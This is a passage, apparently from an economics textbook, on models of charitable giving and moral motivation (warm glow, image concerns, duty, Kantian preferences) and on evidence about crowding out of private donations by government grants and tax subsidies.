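Economists had already broadened the idea of a good before they studied conscience and esteem. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people value the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. A meal provides nutrition and flavour, and a dinner party provides characteristics that neither the food nor the company would provide alone. The consumer maximises U(z), where z = Bx, x is the vector of quantities of goods, and the matrix B gives the amount of each characteristic in one unit of each good.

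Becker's 1965 theory of household production adds time. A household combines purchases x and hours t to make the things it really wants, such as a cooked dinner or a healthy child, so its utility is U(Z₁, …, Z_m), with each Zⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ, tⱼ).

Both theories can keep goods-only utility. As long as B and the functions fⱼ stay fixed, utility still depends, indirectly, on quantities of goods and time. But a model in which a household "produces" health can easily be extended to let it produce self-respect. Nyborg (2008), in *I Don't Want to Hear About it*, does this by treating a good self-image as an output of household production. If self-image depends only on how much money a person gives, an economist can add "donations" to the list of goods and keep goods-only utility. If it also depends on who was watching, what the neighbours gave or what she thinks she owed, the quantities of goods and time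 are not enough to determine her utility.

### Warm glow

The simplest addition is warm glow, the satisfaction a giver gets from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, gave the idea its standard form:

Uᵢ = U(xᵢ, G, gᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the person's own consumption, G is the total supply of the public good and gᵢ is her gift. The gift enters utility twice, once as part of G and once by itself. In Andreoni's terms, someone who cares about G but not about gᵢ itself is a pure altruist, and someone who cares about both G and gᵢ is an impure altruist.

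Suppose a resident in the river example is selfish in the ordinary sense but enjoys giving:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + 12 ln(1 + gᵢ)

Because of the logarithm, each further unit of giving adds less satisfaction than the one before. Putting another 1 in the fund costs her a net 0.6 and adds 12/(1 + gᵢ) to her warm glow. The two are equal when 1 + gᵢ = 20, so she gives 19, at a net cost of 11.4, and gets a warm glow worth about 36. If all four residents are like her, the fund receives 76 and each of them ends up with 111.4 in money, which is more than the 100 of the classical prediction but much less than 160.

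She gives 19 whatever her neighbours do, so she is a poor model of a conditional cooperator. For the same reason, she would keep giving if a government began to pay for the river, which is why warm glow matters in the theory of taxes and grants.

### Social image

Warm glow in this form is a fixed taste. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), argue that much of what people call warm glow is really a concern with what a gift reveals about the giver, and that its strength depends on the circumstances. In slightly simplified notation, a person in their model chooses her contribution g to maximise:

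(v + m·y)g − C(g) + μE(v | g, y) − λE(m | g, y)

The first part contains her direct motives. She gets v from each unit she contributes, and if there is a reward y per unit, she also gets y times m, where m is the value she puts on money. C(g) is the cost. The last two terms represent her concern for her reputation. E(v | g, y) is what observers infer about her public spirit from her contribution and the reward, and E(m | g, y) is what they infer about her greed. The weights μ and λ grow as more people see the contribution or remember it for longer.

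A version of the river fund shows how the inference works. Each resident must give everything or nothing, and giving has a net cost of 60. Each gets some private satisfaction v from giving, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and nobody knows anyone else's v. If giving is private, only the 40% of people with a v above 60 give. If it is public, neighbours can estimate a resident's v from whether she gives. When everyone above some cut-off c gives, they will guess that a giver's v is halfway between c and 100 and a non-giver's is halfway between 0 and c. These guesses differ by 50 wherever the cut-off lies. If a resident values each point of her neighbours' estimate at 0.4, being seen to give is worth 20 to her. The cut-off therefore falls from 60 to 40, and 60% of people give.

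In this example, the reputational reward for giving does not depend on how many others give, but only because v is evenly spread. If very ungenerous people are rare, then as giving spreads, those who still keep their money are increasingly likely to be very ungenerous, so the stigma of not giving grows. The same community could then settle into a habit of either giving or not giving. If exceptionally generous people are rare instead, giving brings honour mainly while few people do it, and it becomes less appealing as it spreads.

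Bénabou and Tirole note that anonymous gifts typically make up less than 1% of donations, although they qualify for the same tax deduction. Some donors presumably leave a name because the form asks for one. In *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, Ariely, Bracha and Meier tested the desire for a good image more directly by varying whether others could see what participants did for a good cause. They found that image was an important motive and that payment weakens it, as the model predicts, because a payment makes good deeds a less reliable sign of virtue.

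### Fundraisers at the door

People who give when asked face to face may enjoy giving, or they may dislike saying no. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, distinguished these motives by sending fundraisers door to door in the Chicago suburbs. The day before the visit, some households received a flyer announcing its time, and some flyers included a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed.

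In their model, a household that opens the door and gives g gets some satisfaction from the gift, whether from altruism or warm glow, but suffers a cost if g is too small:

S(g) = s × (gˢ − g) when g is below gˢ, and zero otherwise

Here gˢ is the smallest gift that feels acceptable, and s measures the strength of the pressure. A household that does not meet the fundraiser feels no such pressure. The flyer should therefore make people who like giving more likely to answer the door, and people who only dislike refusing less likely to.

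The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%. When the flyer had a box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42%, mostly in gifts under $10. The researchers estimated that refusing cost a household the equivalent of $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was in another state. They calculated that the average visit left the household worse off.

An economist who saw only the donations would have concluded that these households valued the charities more than they did. But pressure does not explain all the giving, since most of it continued even when a flyer made refusal easy. The estimates also come from doorstep fundraising, and a person at the door is much harder to ignore than a letter.

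### Duty and moral self-image

Bénabou and Tirole suggest that their model also applies to how people judge themselves, because people remember what they did better than why they did it and later infer their character from their actions. They cite an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people on what mattered in choosing a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top for themselves and social status near the bottom, but they more or less reversed the order when describing their neighbours.

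Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg (2003), in *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation*, gave self-image a moral standard. A person compares what she does with what she thinks she ought to do, and she works out the second by asking which contribution would be best for society if everyone made it. In the version that Nyborg uses, self-image is:

Sᵢ = −d(gᵢ − g*)²

Here g* is the ideal contribution and d measures how much falling short of it hurts.

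In the river fund, if all four residents gave the same amount g, each would end up with 100 + 0.6g, so the ideal contribution is the full 100. A dutiful resident gives until the guilt relieved by another unit, 2d(100 − g), equals that unit's net cost of 0.6. With d = 0.005 she gives 40, and with d = 0.01 she gives 70. She always gives less than she thinks she should, because near the ideal another unit relieves too little guilt to justify its cost.

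The dutiful resident differs from a warm-glow giver in more than her formula, because her giving depends on whether the group gains from contributions. Suppose the cleaning equipment is faulty, and each 1 in the fund brings every resident only 0.2. The group then loses 0.2 on each 1 it contributes, so the ideal contribution drops to zero. The dutiful resident gives nothing, while the warm-glow giver still gives 14.

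Dutiful people and people who give for a warm glow also differ in whether they want to know how much their help is needed. Nyborg considers someone who has heard of a problem but doubts that a contribution would help. If she is dutiful, she has no obligation yet. Learning that contributing is valuable would create one, and learning that it isn't would change nothing. She can only lose by finding out, so she would pay to stay ignorant. A person whose warm glow depends on how much good her gift does would pay to find out, because she might learn that she can help. As Nyborg concedes, she would also be better off if more people fell ill and needed her help, which seems absurd as a description of benevolence.

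Experiments support the first type. Dana and colleagues gave dictators a choice between 5 for each player and 6 for themselves with 1 for the recipient. Most chose 5 each. In another version, the recipient's payoffs were hidden, and taking 6 was equally likely to hurt or help the recipient. Dictators could find out which for free by pressing a button, but only about half did. Someone who simply cared about the recipient would have pressed it. Lazear and colleagues let dictators take their $10 and leave without playing. Total giving dropped to about half, because many people who had shared when they had to choose preferred to avoid the choice.

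In the duty model's formula above, a person who exceeds the ideal feels worse than one who just meets it. Samahita (2013), in *Effect of effort on self-image*, finds this implausible and lets self-image keep rising with effort, so that people may volunteer even when the ideal is to stay at home. The example is a volunteer tourist who flies abroad to build a school, when the same money could have paid for many more local builders. The amendment is reasonable, although such volunteers may just like to travel, a motive that Samahita leaves out for the sake of comparison.

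### Lost wallets in 40 countries

*Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), by Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, reports the largest test of honesty without an audience. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, museums, post offices and other institutions in 355 cities. They said they had found the wallet in the street and had no time to deal with it. The wallets were transparent cases containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held money worth about $13. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner.

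About 40% of people contacted the owner to return the wallet when it held no money, and 51% did when it held some. Money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets holding about $94. The rate in those countries was 46% with no money, 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

A selfish employee should have done the reverse, and so should a mildly altruistic one. Suppose she values the owner's money at a fraction a of her own. If she keeps an amount m, she gains m and the owner loses m, so keeping it is worth (1 − a)m to her. This value rises with m unless she cares about a stranger's money at least as much as her own.

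Concern for the owner played some part. When the researchers left out the key, which is valuable to the owner and useless to anyone else, the rate fell by about 9 percentage points. To explain the effect of money, however, they needed another motive that grows stronger with the sum at stake, and they proposed that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves. In a separate survey, respondents said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it contained money, and even more so if it contained a larger sum.

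Few people predicted that returns would rise with the sum of money. Members of the American public expected them to fall. A sample of 279 academic economists did somewhat better, predicting on average a return rate of about 69% both without money and with the smaller sum, and 66% with the larger one.

Later critics objected to using email as the only measure. In a 2023 study, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China and went back to collect the wallets. The email rate was similar to the original one, but they recovered far more wallets than it suggested, because many employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner without emailing anyone. In the original data, email rates were lower in more collectivist countries. These findings seriously weaken any ranking of countries by honesty. They do less damage to the comparison between wallets with and without money in the same country,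 although money might make a careful employee more likely to send an email instead of just putting the wallet in a drawer.

### The procedure itself

The motives so far concern a person's own act. People may also care how others reach a decision that affects them. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2004), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, argued that economists should include this directly. One simple form is:

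Uᵢ = v(xᵢ) + q(r)

Here r is the procedure that led to the outcome, and q(r) is the value the person puts on it. Under goods-only utility, q is always zero, so a dismissed employee would not care whether anyone listened to her side first.

In a familiar example from the theory of choice under risk, a mother has one sweet and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the sweet to either child directly. If all that matters is who gets the sweet, the toss cannot be better than both of its possible results. Her preference makes sense if "Anna gets the sweet after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Anna gets the sweet because her mother picked her". Economists can describe outcomes that way, but the description then includes how the goods were allocated as well as who received them.

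Benz and Frey compared employees with self-employed people in 23 countries and found that the self-employed were more satisfied with their work, even after allowing for income and hours. They took this as evidence that people value not having a boss. But people who become self-employed may be more contented to begin with. Laboratory evidence avoids this problem. Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005) found that responders in ultimatum experiments accepted an unequal division more readily when a fair lottery produced it than when a proposer chose it. This could reflect respect for a fair procedure, but reciprocity would explain it just as well, since a lottery leaves no one to blame.

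### Commitment

With all of these additions, people in the model still choose whatever leaves them feeling best off. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen argued that people sometimes act out of commitment, which he defined as choosing an act that they believe will bring them less welfare than another act open to them.

The dutiful resident gives to the river fund to escape guilt, so if a pill removed the guilt, she would take the pill and keep the money. A committed resident gives because she thinks she should, and she would still give if she took the pill. She also has no reason to avoid learning whether the fund works, because she wants to do the right thing and needs to know what it is. The dictators who declined to press the button therefore look more like people protecting a self-image than people acting on a commitment.

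Commitment need not violate the rationality axioms. Hausman's babysitter can have a consistent ranking that includes her promise, but that ranking no longer measures her welfare. Sen objected that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, moral judgements and actual choices. He wrote that somebody who could not tell these apart would be "a bit of a fool" (quoted in Hodgson 2012, *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*). Sen wanted a richer structure, in which people also rank the orderings they might act on. A smoker, for example, may wish she preferred not to smoke.

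Rules of conduct can make a person's choices appear to violate the axioms. *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior* (Isaac 1997) discusses Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the largest piece of cake. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, she takes the medium one. Offered only the small and the medium, she takes the small one. An observer who records the pieces by size will conclude that she prefers medium to small and also small to medium. Isaac argues that the inconsistency comes from how the choices are recorded, since the guest has followed one rule throughout. To see this, the observer has to know the rule, which means studying motives that economists had hoped to ignore.

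### What if everyone did the same?

Duty in Brekke and colleagues' model works through self-image. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, put the moral question straight into the utility function. When two people interact, and a person who does x against someone who does y gets the payoff π(x, y), her utility is:

U(x, y) = (1 − k) × π(x, y) + k × π(x, x)

The first term is her actual payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does. At k = 0 she is the classical agent, and at k = 1 she follows Kant's advice to act only on rules she could want everyone to follow.

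The same idea applies to the four residents by the river. Each 1 that such a resident gives costs her a net 0.6, but if everyone gave 1, each would gain 0.6. She therefore gives when 0.6k exceeds 0.6(1 − k), or k > 0.5, and she then gives everything.

A weight of 0.5 was also the threshold for the altruist who values her neighbours' payoffs. The altruist and the Kantian always behave alike in a linear fund, but they can differ when one contribution is enough. Suppose the river needs only one pump, which costs 30 and brings each resident 50. The four residents decide at the same time whether to buy one, and one resident is sure that her neighbour will. If she is an altruist, she saves her money, because a second pump would be useless. If she is a Kantian, she also sees that she would lose 30 by buying it, but she gives weight to the fact that each resident would end up with 120 if everyone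 bought a pump and 100 if nobody did. If she must either buy or not buy, she buys when 20k exceeds 30(1 − k), or k > 0.6. Her expectations of others matter less to her than an altruist's do, and with k = 1 they would not matter at all.

Alger and Weibull derived the formula by asking which preferences would survive if people who earned higher payoffs became more common and nobody could see anyone else's preferences. The result depends on an index of how much more likely people are to meet their own type than they would be by chance. If the index is zero, selfish preferences survive. If it is positive, the stable weight k equals the index, so siblings, whose index is one half, should have k = 0.5. Intuitively, a rare newcomer with different preferences sometimes meets another newcomer, and residents who already act as if others would do the same leave such newcomers nothing to gain. The result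 is a theorem about a model with random pairs, and it does not establish that people have such preferences.

van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for them in the laboratory. They had 136 participants at Tilburg University make choices in 18 short two-person experiments (prisoners' dilemmas, trust and ultimatum experiments) in which one person moves first. Each participant decided in both roles without knowing which would count. "What if the other person did as I do?" then has a clear meaning, because it amounts to playing against oneself. The researchers also asked participants what they expected others to do. Without this, someone who cooperates because she expects cooperation could pass for a Kantian.

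The estimated utility function also allowed for a dislike of being ahead of others and a dislike of being behind them. Two or three preference types described the participants well, and every type combined some Kantian concern with one or both of these dislikes. Adding reciprocity changed the estimates for inequality but barely changed those for Kantian concern. This suggests that the Kantian term captures a motive distinct from the others, at least among these participants at one Dutch university.

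### Does a utility function that can contain anything explain anything?

Utility may now depend on guilt, esteem, procedures and what would happen if everybody acted alike. Becker was happy with such breadth, saying that people maximise welfare as they conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". Alkire and Deneulin quote him in *Individual motivation, its nature, determinants and consequences for within group behavior* and ask whether the theory is then more than a tautology.

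Hodgson develops the objection furthest. He argues that experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise their money payoffs, but that no experiment could refute the claim that they maximise utility, because nobody can observe utility. Someone who takes $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000 may dislike risk. Someone who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a report on mad cow disease in between. Even a cycle like Ines's would not refute utility maximisation, since no two choices take place in exactly the same circumstances.

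Hodgson objects that utility maximisation can be fitted to anything people do, and even to the behaviour of bacteria, so it does not explain why they do it. He does not call the theory a tautology, because it could be false that people maximise anything. Nor does he think that untestable assumptions are always a fault, since every science has some.

The best reply comes from Isaac, who accepts most of this criticism. Isaac agrees that maximisation alone has no empirical content and argues that the content comes from restrictions on what people want. One such restriction, the assumption of self-interest, kept economists from inventing a new source of utility for every puzzle, but the evidence shows that it excludes too much. Those who relax it need to replace it with other restrictions and tie each new motive to something that observers can agree on. Isaac mentions boycotts, in which demand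 for a beer or a newspaper drops after news about how the company treats its workers. A model in which buyers care about this treatment predicts lower sales at the same price and quality, a prediction that sales figures could disprove.

The river fund shows how much can be predicted from a specific motive. The table gives the predicted gifts of four residents in the original fund and after three changes: outsiders refund 0.2 for every 1 given, and the return to each resident is lowered first to 0.3 and then to 0.2.

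| Resident | Original fund | Refund of 0.2 | Return of 0.3 | Return of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm glow of 12 ln(1 + g) | 19 | 29 | 16 | 14 |
| Duty, with d = 0.005 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Kantian, with k = 0.6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Critics are right that an economist who sees a gift of 19 can always find a warm-glow function that produces it. But the same function then predicts a gift of 29 with the refund, and it is wrong if the resident gives 19 again, or 60. The economist could change the function to fit the new gift, but after a few such changes the model has as many adjustable parts as there are observations, and readers can see that it no longer explains them.

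By this standard, some of the added motives are better supported than others. The social pressure explanation led to a risky prediction in the fundraising experiment, since people who simply liked to give should have been more likely to open the door after a flyer. The dislike of feeling like a thief faced an easier test, because it explains an effect of money that few people would have predicted, as the economists' forecasts show. The survey about stealing gives it some support apart from the wallet results. Hodgson's demand for a cause is harder to meet. A formula for warm glow predicts how much a person will give at each price, but it does not explain why giving feels good.

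## Voluntary gifts to public goods

In the river fund, every unit brings the same benefit, so a selfish resident gives nothing even when the fund is empty. With most public goods, each further unit brings less benefit than the one before. A fishing village gains more from its first lifeboat than from its third, and even a selfish villager may want to help pay for the first. Economists who model charity therefore usually assume diminishing benefits.

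Such models predict some giving, but also that a government cannot increase the total by taxing donors and paying the money into the same fund. The second prediction still holds if donors care about other people, but not if they also care about the act of giving.

### Two donors and a lifeboat

Suppose Mira and Jon each have an income of 60 and can give to a lifeboat station. Each has the utility function:

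U = ln x + ln G

Here x is the person's own consumption and G is the total the station receives. When Mira gives another unit, the lost consumption lowers her utility by 1/x and the larger total raises it by 1/G, so she gives until x equals G. If Jon gives nothing, she gives 30. If he gives 20, she also gives 20, and then neither wants to change their gift. The station gets 40, and each has 40 left.

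Both would be better off if each gave 30 and the station got 60. But as in the river fund, neither counts the other's benefit when deciding what to give. Mira also free-rides on Jon's gift, giving half a unit less for each extra unit he gives.

Now suppose the government taxes each of them 5 and gives the 10 to the station. If both cut their gifts to 15, the station still gets 40 (15 + 15 + 10) and each still consumes 40. Since x equals G, neither has a reason to change their gift. The 10 of public money has crowded out exactly 10 of private gifts.

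The result does not depend on the logarithms. Write w for Mira's income and G₋ᵢ for everything the station gets from others, including the government. Her budget is then:

x + G = w + G₋ᵢ

*Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017) calls the right-hand side her social income. The tax lowers w by 5. It also raises G₋ᵢ by 5, because the government gives 10 more and Jon gives 5 less. Her social income is still 80, so if she cares only about x and G, she chooses the same x and G as before.

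Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving income from one donor to another does not change the total supply of the public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved this neutrality result more generally. They also showed that the equilibrium is unique under weak assumptions, so there is no other equilibrium in which the tax raises the total.

The argument does not require Mira to be selfish. She may want the lifeboat because she sails every weekend and might need rescuing, or she may never go to sea and want it for the sake of strangers. Either way, her utility depends on x and G, and a unit from the government does as much for the lifeboat as a unit from her. Becker's Rosa, who cut her gift to her brother by exactly what the government gave him, behaved the same way. To avoid neutrality, a model must include a donor who cares where the money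 comes from.

### Limits and odd consequences

Neutrality holds only if the tax falls on people who give, and takes no more from each than they were giving. If the government taxed Mira and Jon 25 each, they would stop giving and the station would get 50. Taxing someone who gives nothing can also raise the total. Suppose a third neighbour has the same tastes but an income of only 30, too low for him to want to give. If the government takes 6 from him for the station, Mira and Jon cut their gifts by 4 between them, and the total rises from 40 to 42.

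Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review other implications of the model. If Jon loses 10 of income to Mira, she gives 30, he gives 10, and both still consume 40. Donors with the same tastes are therefore equally well off even if their incomes differ. If Jon loses 30 to her, he stops giving and she gives 45. Moving that 30 back would make their incomes equal but reduce the station's total from 45 to 40. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, include this possible drawback of equality among the results that surprised economists in 1986.

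Taking from the poor to give to the rich can even help everyone. Suppose one donor has an income of 100 and ten neighbours have 20 each, all with Mira's utility function. The rich donor gives 50 and the others give nothing. If each neighbour hands the rich donor 1, she gives 55. Each neighbour then consumes 1 less but has 5 more of the public good, and so has higher utility (19 × 55 is more than 20 × 50).

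Neutrality can also extend across charities. If Mira gives only to the lifeboat, Jon gives to the lifeboat and a library, and a third person gives only to the library, then a small transfer from Mira to the third person has no effect, because Jon moves some of his giving from the library to the lifeboat and both totals stay the same. If such chains linked most people in a society, many government transfers would have no effect. These results assume that people care about their gifts only through the total, an assumption that Bernheim (1986) thought had "untenable implications".

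### Why almost nobody would give

The model also predicts who will give, which is easy to check. With Mira's utility function, everyone who gives consumes exactly G, so only people with incomes above G give. As the population grows, G rises and a smaller share of people are rich enough to give. The table assumes that incomes are evenly spread between zero and 100.

| Population | Number who give | Share who give | Total given |
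|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 87 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 98.6 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | 0.14% | 99.9 |

In the model, a million people together would give slightly less than the income of the richest person among them. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, proved more generally that the fraction of people who give falls to zero as the economy grows. He concluded that the model has little, if any, predictive power for charity. Andreoni (2007), in *Charitable Giving*, notes that almost 70% of households in the United States report giving, and that total donations in 2005 came to more than $260 billion.

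This failure is a problem for altruism as well as selfishness. A person who cares deeply about famine relief, but only about the total given, should notice that others already give a great deal and that her $50 hardly changes the total, so she should spend the money on something that nobody else will pay for.

### Adding warm glow

Andreoni's 1990 model, in which the gift itself also enters utility, changes both predictions. Suppose Mira and Jon have the utility function:

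U = ln x + ln G + ln g

Here g is the person's own gift. Giving another unit now adds 1/G + 1/g to utility and still takes away 1/x. With incomes of 60, each person gives 36, and the station gets 72. After the tax of 5 each, each person's gift falls to about 32.4, and the station gets about 74.8, including the government's 10.

The tax no longer leaves Mira in the same position as before, because the 5 she pays in tax reaches the station without giving her any warm glow. She makes up for part of the loss by cutting her gift by less than the tax. The table compares her with three other kinds of donor. In each row, both donors are of the same kind.

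| What the donor cares about, besides consumption | Gift before tax | Gift after tax | Total before | Total after | Gifts crowded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | 20 | 15 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| The total and her own gift | 36 | 32.4 | 72 | 74.8 | 72% |
| Only her own gift | 30 | 27.5 | 60 | 65 | 50% |
| The total and her own gift, counting the tax as a gift | 36 | 31 | 72 | 72 | 100% |

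Someone who cares only about her own gift still gives less after the tax because she is poorer, so a fall in gifts does not prove that donors care about the total. Complete crowding out does not prove that they feel no warm glow either, because they may also feel it when they pay taxes.

Warm glow also explains why so many people give to large charities. If a hundred people had the utility function in the second row, each would give about 30.2, almost the same as people who did not care about the total at all. Ribar and Wilhelm showed in 2002 that, quite generally, only warm glow still affects how much a person gives when others give a lot. The model thus predicts that many people will give to a large charity, and that a grant that costs them nothing will hardly change their gifts.

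### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can test neutrality by taking money from a donor, giving it to the recipient and seeing whether the donor's gift falls by the same amount. In a dictator game that Bolton and Katok ran in 1998, some donors started with $18 and their recipients with $2, while other donors started with $15 and their recipients with $5. If donors cared only about the final division, the second group should have given $3 less than the first. It gave about $2.20 less on average, so crowding out was 74%. Andreoni had found 72% in a public goods experiment in 1993, and later experiments of that type found 90% and 100%.

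Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues argue that we can infer less about motives from these numbers than it seems. When a charity has little money, another dollar does a lot of good, so a donor with mixed motives behaves almost like a pure altruist. As the charity's funds grow, warm glow matters more and crowding out weakens. A single measurement of 80% crowding out could therefore come from a donor who puts four times as much weight on the total as on her own gift, one who weights the two equally, or one who cares only about her own gift.

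They therefore measured crowding out at two levels of giving by others. Each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh could give money to buy books for a particular child whose home had just burned. A foundation gave a fixed sum, and nobody else would buy the child books. In one comparison, the foundation's gift rose from $4 to $10 while the student's own money fell from $46 to $40. In the other, the foundation's gift rose from $28 to $34, and the student's own money again fell by $6.

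Crowding out was 97% at the low level, which is statistically indistinguishable from complete, and 82% at the high level. From the first comparison alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the students were pure altruists. The warm-glow model predicts the drop between the two levels, although the evidence for the drop is not very strong (p = 0.07).

Warm glow accounted for only about 3% of the estimated weight that a typical student put on giving. The choices of 37 students fitted pure altruism, those of 33 fitted a mixture of the two motives and those of 8 fitted warm glow alone. These results are compatible with warm glow explaining why people give to large charities, because with the estimated weights it becomes the only motive at the margin once others have given the child about $62. Most charities receive far more than that, so even a slight taste for giving could matter a great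 deal to them.

Other experiments found stronger signs of warm glow. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, describe one by Crumpler and Grossman (2008) in which participants could not affect how much the charity received, because the experimenter topped up whatever a participant gave to a fixed sum. Still, 57% gave something, and about 20% of the participants' money went to the charity, compared with the roughly 5% predicted using the typical weights from the Pittsburgh study. However, each gift saved the experimenter money, and some participants may have thought it fair to pay their share.

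How a transfer is described also affects giving. Eckel, Grossman and Johnson (2005) gave participants $18 and a charity $2, or participants $15 and the charity $5. When they presented these amounts as the starting position, participants gave about the same in both cases, so there was no crowding out. When they told participants that they had started with $20 and had paid the charity's share as a tax, crowding out was complete. Participants seem to have counted the tax as their own contribution, like the donors in the last row of the table above. Goods-only utility cannot explain the difference, because the amounts were the same under both descriptions.

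### Government grants to real charities

Early field studies mostly found that government grants to charities had little effect on private gifts, and some found that gifts rose. In 1998, however, Payne pointed out that donors also vote. If a town becomes fond of its hospice, residents will give it more money, and the politicians they elect may do so too. A disaster can also raise both kinds of funding. Economists comparing grants with gifts will then see them move together, even if each grant discourages some giving.

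To get around this, economists look for something that changes grants but has no other effect on gifts. Payne used the total amount that governments paid to individuals in each state. Her data showed no crowding out with the older methods, but about 50% crowding out with this one. The estimate is still biased if these payments are related to gifts in some other way, for example because the state of the local economy affects both welfare payments and donations.

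Andreoni and Payne used similar methods in 2011 and found a larger drop in private giving. Among more than 8,000 American charities, mainly in social services, a $1 grant reduced private gifts by roughly 70 to 75 cents. In a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities, the reduction was close to a dollar.

Most of the Canadian fall came from reduced fundraising rather than from donors changing their minds, so the figure is weaker evidence for neutrality than it looks. Charities that receive a grant put less effort into raising money, and people who are not asked often do not give. This accounted for about 77% of the crowding out in Canada and 70 to 100% in the United States. Canadians who gave directly gave slightly more after a grant. The fall was in income from fundraising events such as dinners, and in gifts from foundations and other charities, which probably know more about a charity's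 finances than an ordinary donor does.

The neutrality theorem assumes that donors watch the total and adjust their gifts to it. These studies suggest that many donors do not, and that charities adjust their fundraising instead. That fits the doorstep experiment in Chicago, where giving depended heavily on whether a household met the fundraiser. It also gives governments an option that the theorem rules out, which is to require a charity to keep up its fundraising as a condition of the grant. More fundraising has drawbacks, though, including the discomfort of people who dislike saying no.

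The results do not hold for every kind of charity. Andreoni and Payne report no evidence of crowding out for health or overseas relief organisations, but the estimates are imprecise. A small study of American theatres found that modest grants attracted donations and large ones displaced them. Research grants to universities also seem to attract gifts, perhaps because donors cannot easily judge research and take the grant as a sign of quality.

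### Why the estimates differ

*Government support and charitable donations*, by De Wit and Bekkers, pooled the existing estimates. About two thirds showed crowding out, and one third showed the opposite. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced gifts by 64 cents on average, while in other studies it raised them by 6 cents, according to *Crowding out in context*, a set of slides on the same work.

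This gap exists partly because the two kinds of study measure different things. In most experiments, the participant pays for the grant. In the field, a donor's share of the taxes behind any one grant is tiny, so the grant does not make her noticeably poorer. In the Pittsburgh experiment, when the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same, crowding out fell from 97% to 64% at the low level and from 82% to about 42% at the high level.

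Participants in an experiment also know exactly how much the recipient has, while few donors know what grants a charity receives. An experiment has no fundraisers who might reduce their efforts after a grant. The absence of fundraisers should make crowding out smaller in the laboratory than in the field, so it cannot explain the gap between the averages. But it suggests that laboratory and field estimates of 70% crowding out may agree only by coincidence.

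A second meta-analysis, *The Philanthropic Consequence of Government Grants to Nonprofit Organizations*, combined 637 estimates from 60 studies and found a correlation of 0.01 to 0.06 between grants and gifts. It concluded that grants have almost no effect on gifts and that the debate might be unfounded. This conclusion is too strong, because averaging does not remove a bias that many of the studies share. Payne estimated crowding out of either zero or 50% from the same data, depending on whether she corrected for that bias. The average could also be near zero because grants reduce gifts to homeless shelters and increase gifts to universities.

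More recent work has not settled the matter. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared economic, political, signalling and organisational explanations and found that none accounts for the spread of results. In March 2026, ERNOP, a European network of philanthropy researchers, still described the findings as mixed. It attributed this partly to studies that covered a single country or used national totals, and presented a comparison of 19 countries that matches public spending with private giving in each field of welfare.

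For social services, the best-identified studies point to substantial crowding out, mostly through reduced fundraising. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* calls crowding out a hidden cost of public spending. In the warm-glow example, the government has to collect 10 in taxes to raise the station's total by 2.8. Mira and Jon spend the other 7.2 on themselves, so it is not wasted, but the costs of collecting taxes apply to the whole 10.

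### Refunds instead of grants

A government can also use the tax money to make giving cheaper. Suppose it taxes the original Mira and Jon, who care only about consumption and the total, 15 each and uses the money to refund half of every gift. If each treats the tax bill as fixed, each gives 30 and gets 15 back. The station then receives 60, the amount that suits them both best, instead of 40. A small grant would not have raised the total, because it leaves the price of giving unchanged.

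Many countries let donors deduct gifts from taxable income, so a $1 gift costs someone who pays tax at 30% only 70 cents. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity, the percentage change in giving when this price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is below −1, charities gain more than the government loses in revenue.

Until 1995, most estimates of the price elasticity of giving were between −1.1 and −1.3. Randolph then followed the same taxpayers through two American tax reforms and found an elasticity of only −0.51 for lasting changes in price, against −1.55 for temporary ones. Donors had apparently been moving their gifts into years when the deduction was worth more, and earlier estimates had counted this change in timing as extra generosity. A later study with similar data but a different method found −1.26 for lasting changes, which is within the earlier range. In 2007, Andreoni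 considered the question unsettled.

Donors also respond to the form of the subsidy. In Britain, the government adds money to many gifts, and higher-rate taxpayers can claim a further refund for themselves. Scharf and Smith (2010) asked these taxpayers how they would react to an increase in either subsidy. The two increases were worth the same, but donors said they would respond more to a larger payment to the charity than to a larger refund.

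## Given tastes and the effect of incentives on motives

The predictions about refunds and grants relied on the assumption of given tastes. A refund made Mira's gift cheaper but did not change how much she cared about the lifeboat. Her tastes could still change over the years for reasons unrelated to the policy.

If the assumption is wrong, paying people to do good could lead them to do less of it.

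### The case for fixed tastes

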